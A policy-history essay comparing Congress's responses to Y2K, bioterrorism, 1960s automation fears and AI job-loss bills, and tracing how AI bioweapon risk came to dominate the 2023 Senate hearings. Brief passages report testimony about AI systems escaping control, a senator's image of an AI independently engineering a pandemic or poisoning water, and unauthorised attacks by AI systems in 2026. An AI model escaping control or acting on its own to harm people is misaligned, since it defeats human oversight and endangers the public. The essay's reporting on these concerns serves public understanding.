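In February 1998 Clinton created a council to coordinate the year 2000 work, and the Senate set up its special committee in April. Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the committee, said in June that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. By March 1999 the committee was dismissing talk of the end of civilisation but still warning of serious disruption, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

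Congress focused much of its effort on lawsuits. Companies were reluctant to tell one another about faults and remedies because a customer might later use their statements in court. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited that use. The Y2K Act of July 1999 gave companies up to 90 days to fix a failure before a customer could sue, and it capped some damages. Neither law ordered private companies to repair anything, but the companies already had strong reasons to do so, and the laws removed some obstacles.

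Estimates of the worldwide cost run from about $300 billion, in The Conversation, to as much as $500 billion. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000, power stayed on, banks opened and aeroplanes flew, but the Pentagon lost data from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

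### Were the repairs necessary?

In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem, and many small American businesses had made few preparations. None of them suffered noticeably. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke, and saved thorough checks for a few critical systems.

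He also argues that the evidence was available in advance. Many programs process future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some failures should have come early. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to spread the alarm, expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur in 1999. On that estimate, 2000 would bring about twice as many, and nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999. But many of the organisations that avoided early failures had already repaired their computers, so their success does not show what would have happened otherwise. The president's council also cited surveys in which more than 70 per cent of companies reported date failures before the end of 1999, almost all unnoticed by the public. The fault was therefore real, but businesses could often deal with it as it appeared.

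Defenders of the repairs dispute the foreign comparisons. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replied that big companies in Italy and Spain had done the work even though their governments said less about it, and that countries that started later could learn from those that had paid to go first. The Conversation adds that software companies distributed corrections worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves. According to Deseret News, Bennett told the Senate that there had been more problems abroad than the press knew of, because people were embarrassed to mention them.

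Quiggin replies that if Italy could rely on corrections written in other countries, Australia could have done the same. This is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have relied on others, since somebody had to write the corrections. His comparison is stronger evidence against the forecasts of collapse. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* names Russia, China and small African countries as places that spent little and had few problems. Some of these relied less on computers than the United States did, but Italy used them widely. If unrepaired chips could have brought down power grids, at least one of these countries should have had blackouts.

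Programmers could see the large, old programs that ran pensions, payrolls and bank accounts fail in tests, so repairing them probably prevented many failures. Searching for faulty chips and checking small office systems were much harder to justify. Nobody knows how the $300 billion or more was divided between these two kinds of work, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. Quiggin notes that Australia's national effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs with benefits.

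### Why success looks like a false alarm

As with recombinant DNA, the quiet outcome could mean either that the precautions had worked or that the danger had never existed. Suppose someone in 1999 saw a 50 per cent chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 90 per cent chance that repairs would prevent such a disaster. A quiet New Year would then be almost as likely if the danger was real as if it was imaginary, so they should lower their 50 per cent estimate only to about 47. They would learn far more from a place that made no repairs, which is why the argument over the bug keeps returning to Italy.

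Most people do not reason this way. They remember a lot of worry and then nothing. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned the bug and found that more than 100 referred to either an unfounded scare or the boom and slump in equipment spending. The officials in charge were also hard to believe, because they would have claimed success whether or not their work had been necessary. They also had good reason to overspend, since a manager who skipped the repairs and then suffered a breakdown could expect blame and a lawsuit, while paying for too many repairs carried little risk.

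Clinton expected the same fate for his germ programme. He told the reporters in 1999 that he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say in 20 years that he was a kook and that nothing had happened, in no small measure because of his efforts. That credit is doubtful, because a stockpile of antibiotics mainly helps people after an attack, whereas repairing a date prevents the failure. The absence of a large germ attack is therefore weak evidence about whether the stockpile was worth buying. A better test is how well it works when people need it, as they did in 2001.

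### An enemy and a deadline

The year 2000 bug had a known cause, a repair that programmers could test, and a deadline that no one could postpone. The deadline forced legislators to act before public interest faded, and forecasters knew that everyone would soon see whether they had been right. Germ terrorism had none of these features, but it had a vivid story, an enemy, and the qualities that Slovic linked to dread.

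Acting on either warning required little sacrifice from people with the power to resist. The computer laws protected businesses from lawsuits, although trial lawyers objected, and the germ programme gave money to laboratories, hospitals and drug companies. Kennedy's recombinant DNA bill, by contrast, had failed partly because scientists resisted it. Barbara Rosenberg, one of the seven experts at the April 1998 meeting, also had little success when she urged Clinton to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators were discussing international inspections, which would have opened American laboratories and companies to foreign inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement.

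Bennett disbanded his committee on 29 February 2000, declaring the year 2000 bug dead. The germ programme had no such end date and acquired university centres, contractors and a permanent stockpile, which hospitals drew on during the COVID-19 pandemic. Years without an attack could not show that the warning had been wrong. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy, acknowledged that terrorists had tried only crude weapons of low lethality since 2001, but warned that AI and synthetic biology would probably let them create pathogens.

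## Warnings about jobs, in the 1960s and since 2025

Congress finds it harder to act on lost jobs than on germ weapons or the year 2000 bug, because employers buy labour-saving machines partly to spend less on wages. It has twice faced large-scale warnings about jobs. In the early 1960s, when the warnings were about automatic production lines and the first office computers, it set up a national retraining programme. Since spring 2025, members have introduced at least ten bills on AI and employment, but none had become law by early December 2026.

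### The automation alarm

American unemployment rose to 7.5 per cent in the 1958 recession and 7.1 per cent in the 1961 recession, and it did not return to its mid-1950s level in between. Some economists blamed automation, which they said had removed jobs that poorly educated workers could do and left openings they could not fill. That diagnosis called for training. President Kennedy's economic advisers thought that people and businesses were buying too little, which called for a tax cut.

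Congress first responded to automation by funding training. A House subcommittee under Elmer Holland, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held hearings on automation in 1961. In February 1962 President Kennedy told reporters that the main domestic challenge of the decade was to keep everyone employed while machines replaced men. The next month he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which authorised $435 million over three years. State employment offices chose unemployed people for courses, and the federal government paid them an allowance of about the same size as an unemployment benefit while they trained. In 1963 Congress also expanded vocational education, by votes of 377 to 21 in the House and 82 to 4 in the Senate.

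The training act was meant for experienced workers whose skills had lost their value, but many of them found new jobs as the economy recovered. By 1966 the Labor Department was reserving about two-thirds of its effort for poor and badly educated people. The economist Orley Ashenfelter later found that men who trained in 1964 earned an extra $150 to $500 a year at first, and perhaps half that after five years. Women gained $300 to $600, and their gains lasted. The courses helped the people who took them, but on a scale far too small to offset mass unemployment.

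On 22 March 1964, more than thirty activists, professors and technologists sent President Johnson a more radical proposal, a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution", which dealt with automation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. They argued that computers joined to automatic machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people received their income through a job, so those without one would be unable to buy what the machines made. They therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

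Johnson chose to have the issue studied, and at his request Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966.

The commission found that technical change had sped up only moderately. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent over the previous four decades. The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand. It thought technology helped to determine which workers lost their jobs, but the number who did depended on total spending. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commissioners wrote. They still wanted a good deal of government action, including half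 a million public jobs for people whom employers would not hire, and a minimum income for poor families. The union members on the commission complained that the report lacked urgency.

By then the problem had largely gone away, as the annual averages show:

| Year | Unemployment | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | House hearings on automation |
| 1962 | 5.5% | Manpower Development and Training Act |
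| 1963 | 5.7% | Vocational Education Act |
| 1964 | 5.2% | Tax cut; "The Triple Revolution"; Congress creates the commission |
| 1965 | 4.5% | United States sends combat troops to Vietnam |
| 1966 | 3.8% | The commission reports |
| 1969 | 3.5% | Lowest average of the decade |

The boldest warning came when unemployment was already falling, which fits Downs's view that public alarm follows real conditions rather loosely. The later figures also support the commission's diagnosis, since employers kept installing machines, yet unemployment fell once the tax cut and then the war raised spending. This evidence is imperfect, because the draft took hundreds of thousands of young men out of the labour market, and in 1966 the unemployment rate for non-white workers was still about twice the white rate. But there was no longer an evident national shortage of jobs, and Congress lost interest in the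 subject.

Congress continued federal job training after the alarm faded, replacing the 1962 act in 1973 and renewing the training under several names since. The government tested a version of the guaranteed income in several places from 1968. The House passed President Nixon's plan for a minimum family income in 1970, but the Senate never did.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He thought this might push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The rate was then a little over 4 per cent, and even 10 per cent would be well above any rate in the 1960s.

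Amodei knew better than most people what the next models would be able to do, but he also had a commercial reason to make them sound powerful. His forecast also depended on how fast employers would change their habits, about which he had no special knowledge. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, an October 2026 survey of the resulting bills, noted that such projections had not materialised, but the five years in Amodei's forecast were not yet over.

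### Counting jobs and paying for them

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from a research institute that studies AI policy, counted six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that dealt explicitly with AI and the labour market. The bills mainly aimed to collect data and support training. One, from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission on the future economy, much as Congress did in 1964.

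The best known of the six is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would make listed companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department about layoffs due to AI, but it would not limit layoffs. According to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), they would also have to report hiring, retraining and posts left unfilled, and the government would publish the results regularly.

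Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, followed in December with the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. A later, milder bill from Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, would let companies choose whether to share data about how they use AI, and officials could not hold a refusal against them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*.

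Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, went much further, calling for a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation a machine could do, so the number is weak evidence.

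In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, put the value of the resulting fund at about $7 trillion. It would at first pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 for each American. Like the guaranteed income of 1964, the fund would give people money without requiring them to have a job. But nobody could live on $1,000 a year, and people who lost office jobs would get the same amount as people who kept them.

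Democrats in both chambers then proposed more conventional ways to raise and spend money. In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the money would pay for work such as building homes and caring for children and the elderly. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed taxing large technology companies to fund benefits and training. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) lists the presidents of the Teamsters and of a national teachers' union among his supporters.

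Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a bill on unemployment insurance on 23 October. States usually pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would allow 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, and would cover more kinds of workers. All of the bill's co-sponsors were Democrats.

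These bills made little progress. The Hawley–Warner bill went to the Senate's labour committee, and PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* still listed it there in September 2026. In October, World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language summary of New York Times reporting, said that this bill and similar ones had stalled, with most Republicans following President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* reviewed the labour business that Congress might finish in its last three weeks and did not mention any bill on AI and jobs. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

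The administration acted on one small part of the agenda without needing a new law, as officials had with the recombinant DNA guidelines. FedScoop reported that the Labor Department was close to opening an AI workforce hub, which the PREPARE Act would also require.

The next Congress looks more favourable. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, Wyden is due to lead the Finance Committee, and Sanders is expected to take over the labour committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto what passes. The bills that only gather information have a better chance than the taxes because they already have Republican sponsors.

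### What the employment figures show

At a hearing on AI and jobs in July 2026, senators heard little support for a forecast of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told them that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. She said the figures for young workers in the most exposed occupations looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. Roll Call also quoted Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring people for their skills. He feared that companies would automate the tasks from which junior staff learn and end up without experienced managers.

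The most discussed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper on payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others since late 2022. Their August 2026 update found that the gap had grown to 19 per cent, but found no widespread displacement. These figures compare the group's employment with that of its peers, so they do not mean that a fifth of young workers had lost their jobs.

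Some economists think remote work explains the gap better than AI does. Most jobs exposed to AI involve computer work that many people can do from home. Beginners learn less when experienced colleagues work elsewhere, so a company with remote staff may prefer to hire people who already know the work. This would produce much the same pattern in the payroll data even if AI had replaced nobody. In their first paper, the Stanford researchers replied that the decline remained when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. This is evidence that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it.

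In September 2026 another researcher, Wu, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. This finding and the Stanford result could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. One who returns to university does not count as unemployed either, unless she is also looking for work. If both findings are right, some young people have suffered a real loss, but a much smaller one than Amodei predicted.

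Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that AI-driven layoffs had already put more than 100,000 Americans out of work, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. Such totals depend heavily on what employers say. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that has replaced people with AI may prefer to keep quiet. GovAI questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, but the Hawley–Warner bill rests on the assumption that employers can. The bill would also be poorly suited to measuring reduced hiring of beginners, the harm for which the evidence is best, because a company that stops hiring them lays nobody off and may not be able to say how many it would otherwise have hired.

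### Why nobody proposes to test models for job losses

Testing whether a model can help make weapons is useful because the developer can act on the result. If the model gives a novice real help in making a virus, the developer can train it to refuse such requests, and ordinary customers lose very little. But a model that drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer is a good product. The lawyer might lose her job or serve more clients, depending on her employer and on how much more legal work people want at a lower price. A tester can't observe either of those factors in the model.

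Lawmakers are therefore left to deal with the consequences. They can count the people affected, support or retrain them, and impose a tax to pay for it. The PREPARE Act comes closest to setting a test for AI models, since it would create benchmarks of which tasks AI can automate. But the benchmarks are meant to identify who needs retraining, and developers would not have to pass them before releasing a model.

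The same politicians propose different remedies when they describe different dangers. Hawley wants companies to report the jobs that AI replaces. He also wants developers to be criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their AI agents if they failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Casar proposes a tax in response to unemployment. In September 2026, he and Sanders also proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Differences between politicians cannot explain these contrasts. However, hacking is also a crime that has already happened, which could matter as much as the choice of example.

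There are partial exceptions. Sanders cited the millions of jobs at risk in the same speech in which he supported a halt to advanced AI, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders, yapay zekanın "ulusal acil durum" teşkil ettiğini söyledi*. His public fund would also come with a commission that could block company decisions that hurt Americans. Legislators can use unemployment to argue for restraining the technology itself, but few have, and a halt would also stop the uses of AI that create jobs or lower prices.

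Kingdon's account suggests that these remedies were also chosen because they already existed. The labour and finance committees have run training grants and unemployment insurance for decades. The COVID-19 pandemic exposed serious weaknesses in unemployment insurance that Congress has still not fixed, and fear of AI gave Wyden a new chance to try.

### Who objects to a jobs bill

Republicans have joined Democrats in sponsoring bills to measure job losses, but the bills to raise benefits or tax AI companies have come from Democrats and Sanders. The parties usually divide this way over taxes and social insurance, and AI has done little to change that. The division doesn't extend to defence against weapons. Republicans who dislike business regulation have often voted to spend on security, as they did in the unanimous Senate vote for Project BioShield. In November 2026, Ted Cruz of Texas, the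 Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped for agreement with Democrats on AI and named "catastrophic risk" as the subject.

Rules on weapons and rules on jobs also affect different interest groups outside Congress. Rules against AI-assisted weapons would burden a small number of developers and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, and no legitimate business profits from such attacks. Labour-saving AI benefits every employer that hopes to cut its wage bill, so a strict law on jobs could draw opposition from banks, insurers and retailers that have no stake in how developers test for weapons risks. Unions are natural allies of a jobs bill but have no particular reason to lobby on virus research. A voluntary survey would cost AI companies almost nothing, so they can accept it more easily than a tax on each token or the loss of half their shares.

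### Would fear for jobs last longer?

All this makes jobs look like a poor choice of warning for anyone who wants a law soon, but there is a case for it over the longer run. People who will never meet a terrorist or read a safety report have jobs, or children looking for one. Officials publish unemployment figures every month, whereas a hacking incident drops out of the news. Unions can keep up the pressure between elections, and the workers at risk this time include graduates and office staff, who vote at high rates. Some politicians have long ranked job losses first among AI's dangers. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal called them perhaps his biggest nightmare about AI.

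The polls do not yet show whether this is right. Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll from November 2026 in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is better evidence of how much the issue matters to voters than a poll asking whether they are worried, but it does not separate jobs from electricity bills, local building projects and everything else people dislike about AI. Message tests that compare warnings about jobs with warnings about extinction are more specific, but they usually measure reactions to a single text and cannot show what people will care about in three years.

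In December 2026 the members preparing to take over Congress were concentrating on dangers other than job losses. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described plans that centred on loss of control and cyberattacks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, still had workers on his agenda, along with national security and consumers. Unauthorised attacks by AI systems that year had provided vivid examples of the other dangers, while the predicted unemployment had not arrived.

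Judging by the 1960s, political pressure over jobs lasts about as long as the shortage of jobs. If Amodei proves right, no other warning about AI is likely to create as much pressure. If AI mainly slows the hiring of beginners, the pressure will probably be weaker than the harm warrants, because graduates who can't find work rarely learn why. A regular official count would reveal some of that harm and give reporters a reason to keep covering it, so the modest reporting bills could matter more politically than their contents suggest. A low count, however, would reduce the pressure, and legislators might stop worrying too early.

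## How biological weapons became the leading AI example

The best-known warning about AI in spring 2023 did not mention biological weapons. That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's first hearings on ChatGPT, ranked job losses first among AI's dangers. By the end of October, President Biden had signed an order with a special rule for AI models trained on biological data. In April 2024, four senators proposed licences for the most powerful models, partly to keep them from helping terrorists make biological weapons.

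### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate every job and eventually replace humanity, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. No leading company stopped, and in July Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and said he did not expect a pause.

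On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind. The statement included no explanation of how AI could cause extinction, which made it easy to sign, and it mentioned pandemics only as a comparison.

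A Senate hearing two weeks earlier had already shown that a warning could be misunderstood if it didn't explain how AI would cause the harm. On 16 May Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

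Blumenthal was more careful than he seems when people who worry about extinction retell this exchange as a comic misunderstanding, which they often do. He said "may" and then asked Altman what his own biggest nightmare was. Altman talked only about employment, saying that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that it did tasks and not whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had never said what was. Altman answered that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, which "could happen a lot of different ways".

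The senator guessed at a cause, and Altman, who could have corrected him, twice declined to name one. Later in the hearing Altman suggested that the government require a licence for models able to help create new biological agents, but only as one possible threshold, alongside the ability to manipulate people. The senators had more familiar worries. Josh Hawley of Missouri asked about models that predict public opinion and could help campaigns steer voters. Richard Durbin of Illinois did not want to repeat the legal immunity Congress had given social media companies, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defended Nashville's songwriters.

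### Amodei's warning

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard a much more specific warning. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped AI's risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks such as bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation had already arrived or soon would. In two to three years, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, above all with biology. In the long term, systems that acted on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity. He noted that employment did not fit neatly into any period.

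Amodei wanted senators to concentrate on the middle period because he thought the "abstract and distant nature" of the long-term risks made them hard to approach through policy, though he believed they were at least potentially real. He wrote that it might be best to deal with more imminent risks first, as practice. He evidently took biological weapons seriously for their own sake, but he also used them to get legislators started on the problem of control.

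Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity specialists. Amodei reported that some steps in causing biological harm require expert knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of that summer could supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models could supply all of it within two to three years. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had already raised the subject in the Senate in March, and Amodei cited his testimony.

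Amodei did not give the details of the study, so outsiders could not check the finding or the extrapolation. He had a good reason to withhold the details, because a list of what AI could not yet explain would tell a terrorist which expertise to look for elsewhere. He offered senators a private briefing and wrote that every official Anthropic had already briefed had found the results disquieting.

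Amodei's main proposal was that new models should have to pass safety tests, much as cars and aeroplanes do. Testers would give priority to national security, including biological misuse, but could go on to measure bias, misinformation and a system's ability to escape control. In the hearing he called testing a scaffolding Congress could build on. The scientists at Asilomar had framed their concern narrowly and ended up with narrow rules about containment, but Amodei hoped the example of biological misuse would lead to a broad institution. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow the development of AI substantially.

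The forecast lost some of its qualifications on the way to the public. Amodei had written that models might supply all the missing steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", but he left out that condition when he spoke the same sentence aloud. Blumenthal had already told the room that some of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter, according to the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indiana business newspaper IBJ, gave the time as "as little as two years". By the end of the afternoon, Amodei was telling Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026, with perhaps some chance of 2024.

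### What the senators asked about

Most of the senators' questions that afternoon were about subjects other than biological weapons. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site, published the whole exchange in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Blumenthal first asked about the integrity of the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about fake political videos and about scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice on the phone. Blackburn asked about privacy and about musicians who lose income when software copies their style.

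Hawley asked how large a stake Google held in Anthropic. On national security, he asked where the chips came from and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. He then read out a newspaper report that Kenyan workers had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. These questions fitted the four priorities he had listed at the start: workers, children, consumers and national security.

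Only Blumenthal pursued the biological danger, but he described it differently from Amodei. Amodei had described a person who uses a chatbot to make a weapon. Blumenthal said superhuman AI made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", or decide on its own to contaminate Washington's water supply. He had combined the biological threat with the runaway machine, which he said was the image that most gripped his constituents. Amodei separated the two again in his reply, saying he expected the danger from truly autonomous models to come later than the biological risks, though perhaps not much later.

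Blumenthal eventually asked whether a law should set qualifications for people who test AI models on biology. Anthropic had used leading specialists to test its model, while another company had apparently used graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but warned against making the requirements too rigid, since people were still learning which tests worked.

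News coverage gave bioweapons more prominence than the senators' questions at the hearing had. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report with Anthropic's warning about bioweapons. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), which mistakenly called Amodei a senator, reported that members of both parties had expressed alarm about a biological attack. The senators' own publicity was closer to what they had asked. Blumenthal's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, began with election security. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hawley's office highlighted the role of Big Tech, supply chains and jobs sent abroad.

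Reporters understandably focused on a chief executive's warning that products like his own may help terrorists, which was more newsworthy than a question about watermarks on videos. But a staff member who followed the hearing through the press would have concluded that senators were now worried about biological weapons, when at most one of them was.

### A special rule for biology

The example had more success with the executive branch. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models and to report their safety test results. The order defined "very large" by the number of operations, or single calculations, used in training, which is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, more than any company was known to have used then. For models trained mainly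 on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

This special rule dealt with a different danger from the one Amodei had described to the Senate. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways in which AI might increase the risk of an attack. A chatbot might give an unskilled person the knowledge to plan one, or a design tool trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text might help a skilled biologist make a germ more dangerous. Amodei had warned about chatbots, but the lower threshold applied to design tools. Chatbots remained under the general threshold, although testers had to check whether those that crossed it could help with biological weapons. The lower threshold did reach real products, since in 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein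 model trained with about ten times that amount of computation.

The order also required agencies that fund biological research to make grant recipients, as a condition of funding, buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting thresholds. The biological example remained in use under the new administration. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for screening of DNA orders and for government tests of the most capable models for national security risks, including biological ones.

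The clearest result in Congress was a framework that four senators published in April 2024. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. The framework covered only four extreme risks, which were biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to know their customers. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, and get a licence before releasing it. Licensing officials would consider only whether the developer had taken sufficient precautions against the four risks.

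The senators left open whether the oversight body should be a new agency, part of an existing department or a committee of several. They suggested the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not the lower one for biology, so their framework would not have covered most specialised design tools. In December 2024 they turned it into a bill, with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

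### Why the example travelled

Legislators could take the biological weapons example seriously largely without settling how intelligent machines might behave. Amodei conceded that his long-term risks might sound like science fiction. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told Politico that he had some concern about a "Terminator nightmare" but worried more about software that already sorted job applications. A senator with the same priorities could still accept that a chatbot might give a useful answer to a dangerous question. In that scenario, the chatbot does what its user asks, and the user is a criminal under laws that Congress had already passed.

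Bioterrorism has no lobby behind it. Several departments had worked on defences against it since the 1990s, when the novel *The Cobra Event* helped to promote the subject, so Biden could give them new tasks without asking Congress to create anything. When discussing misinformation, by contrast, Blumenthal and Russell both felt obliged to say they did not want a "ministry of truth".

The example also suited some companies. Amodei told the senators that a developer who keeps control of a model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it, while one who publishes a model for anyone to download can do neither. He said that the open models of 2023 posed relatively limited risks but that the trend was very dangerous. Russell compared the publishers of such models to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. The argument about control is sound, since nobody can recall a downloaded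 file, but it also favours Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not publish their best models, over competitors such as Meta that published theirs.

### Funded fellows

Some researchers in Washington thought the example owed its success more to money than to its merits. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published at the end of 2023, described the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has become deeply concerned about AI. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation paid for programmes that placed staff in federal agencies and congressional offices. AI and biosecurity staff it funded worked for all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had asked to help him investigate AI.

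RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and Politico reported that RAND played a crucial role in drafting Biden's order. One researcher, who asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, described the effect as "having that messaging constantly in your face". The researcher also complained that Washington had skipped research into whether there is a risk at all. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said everything in one study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding was available through Google.

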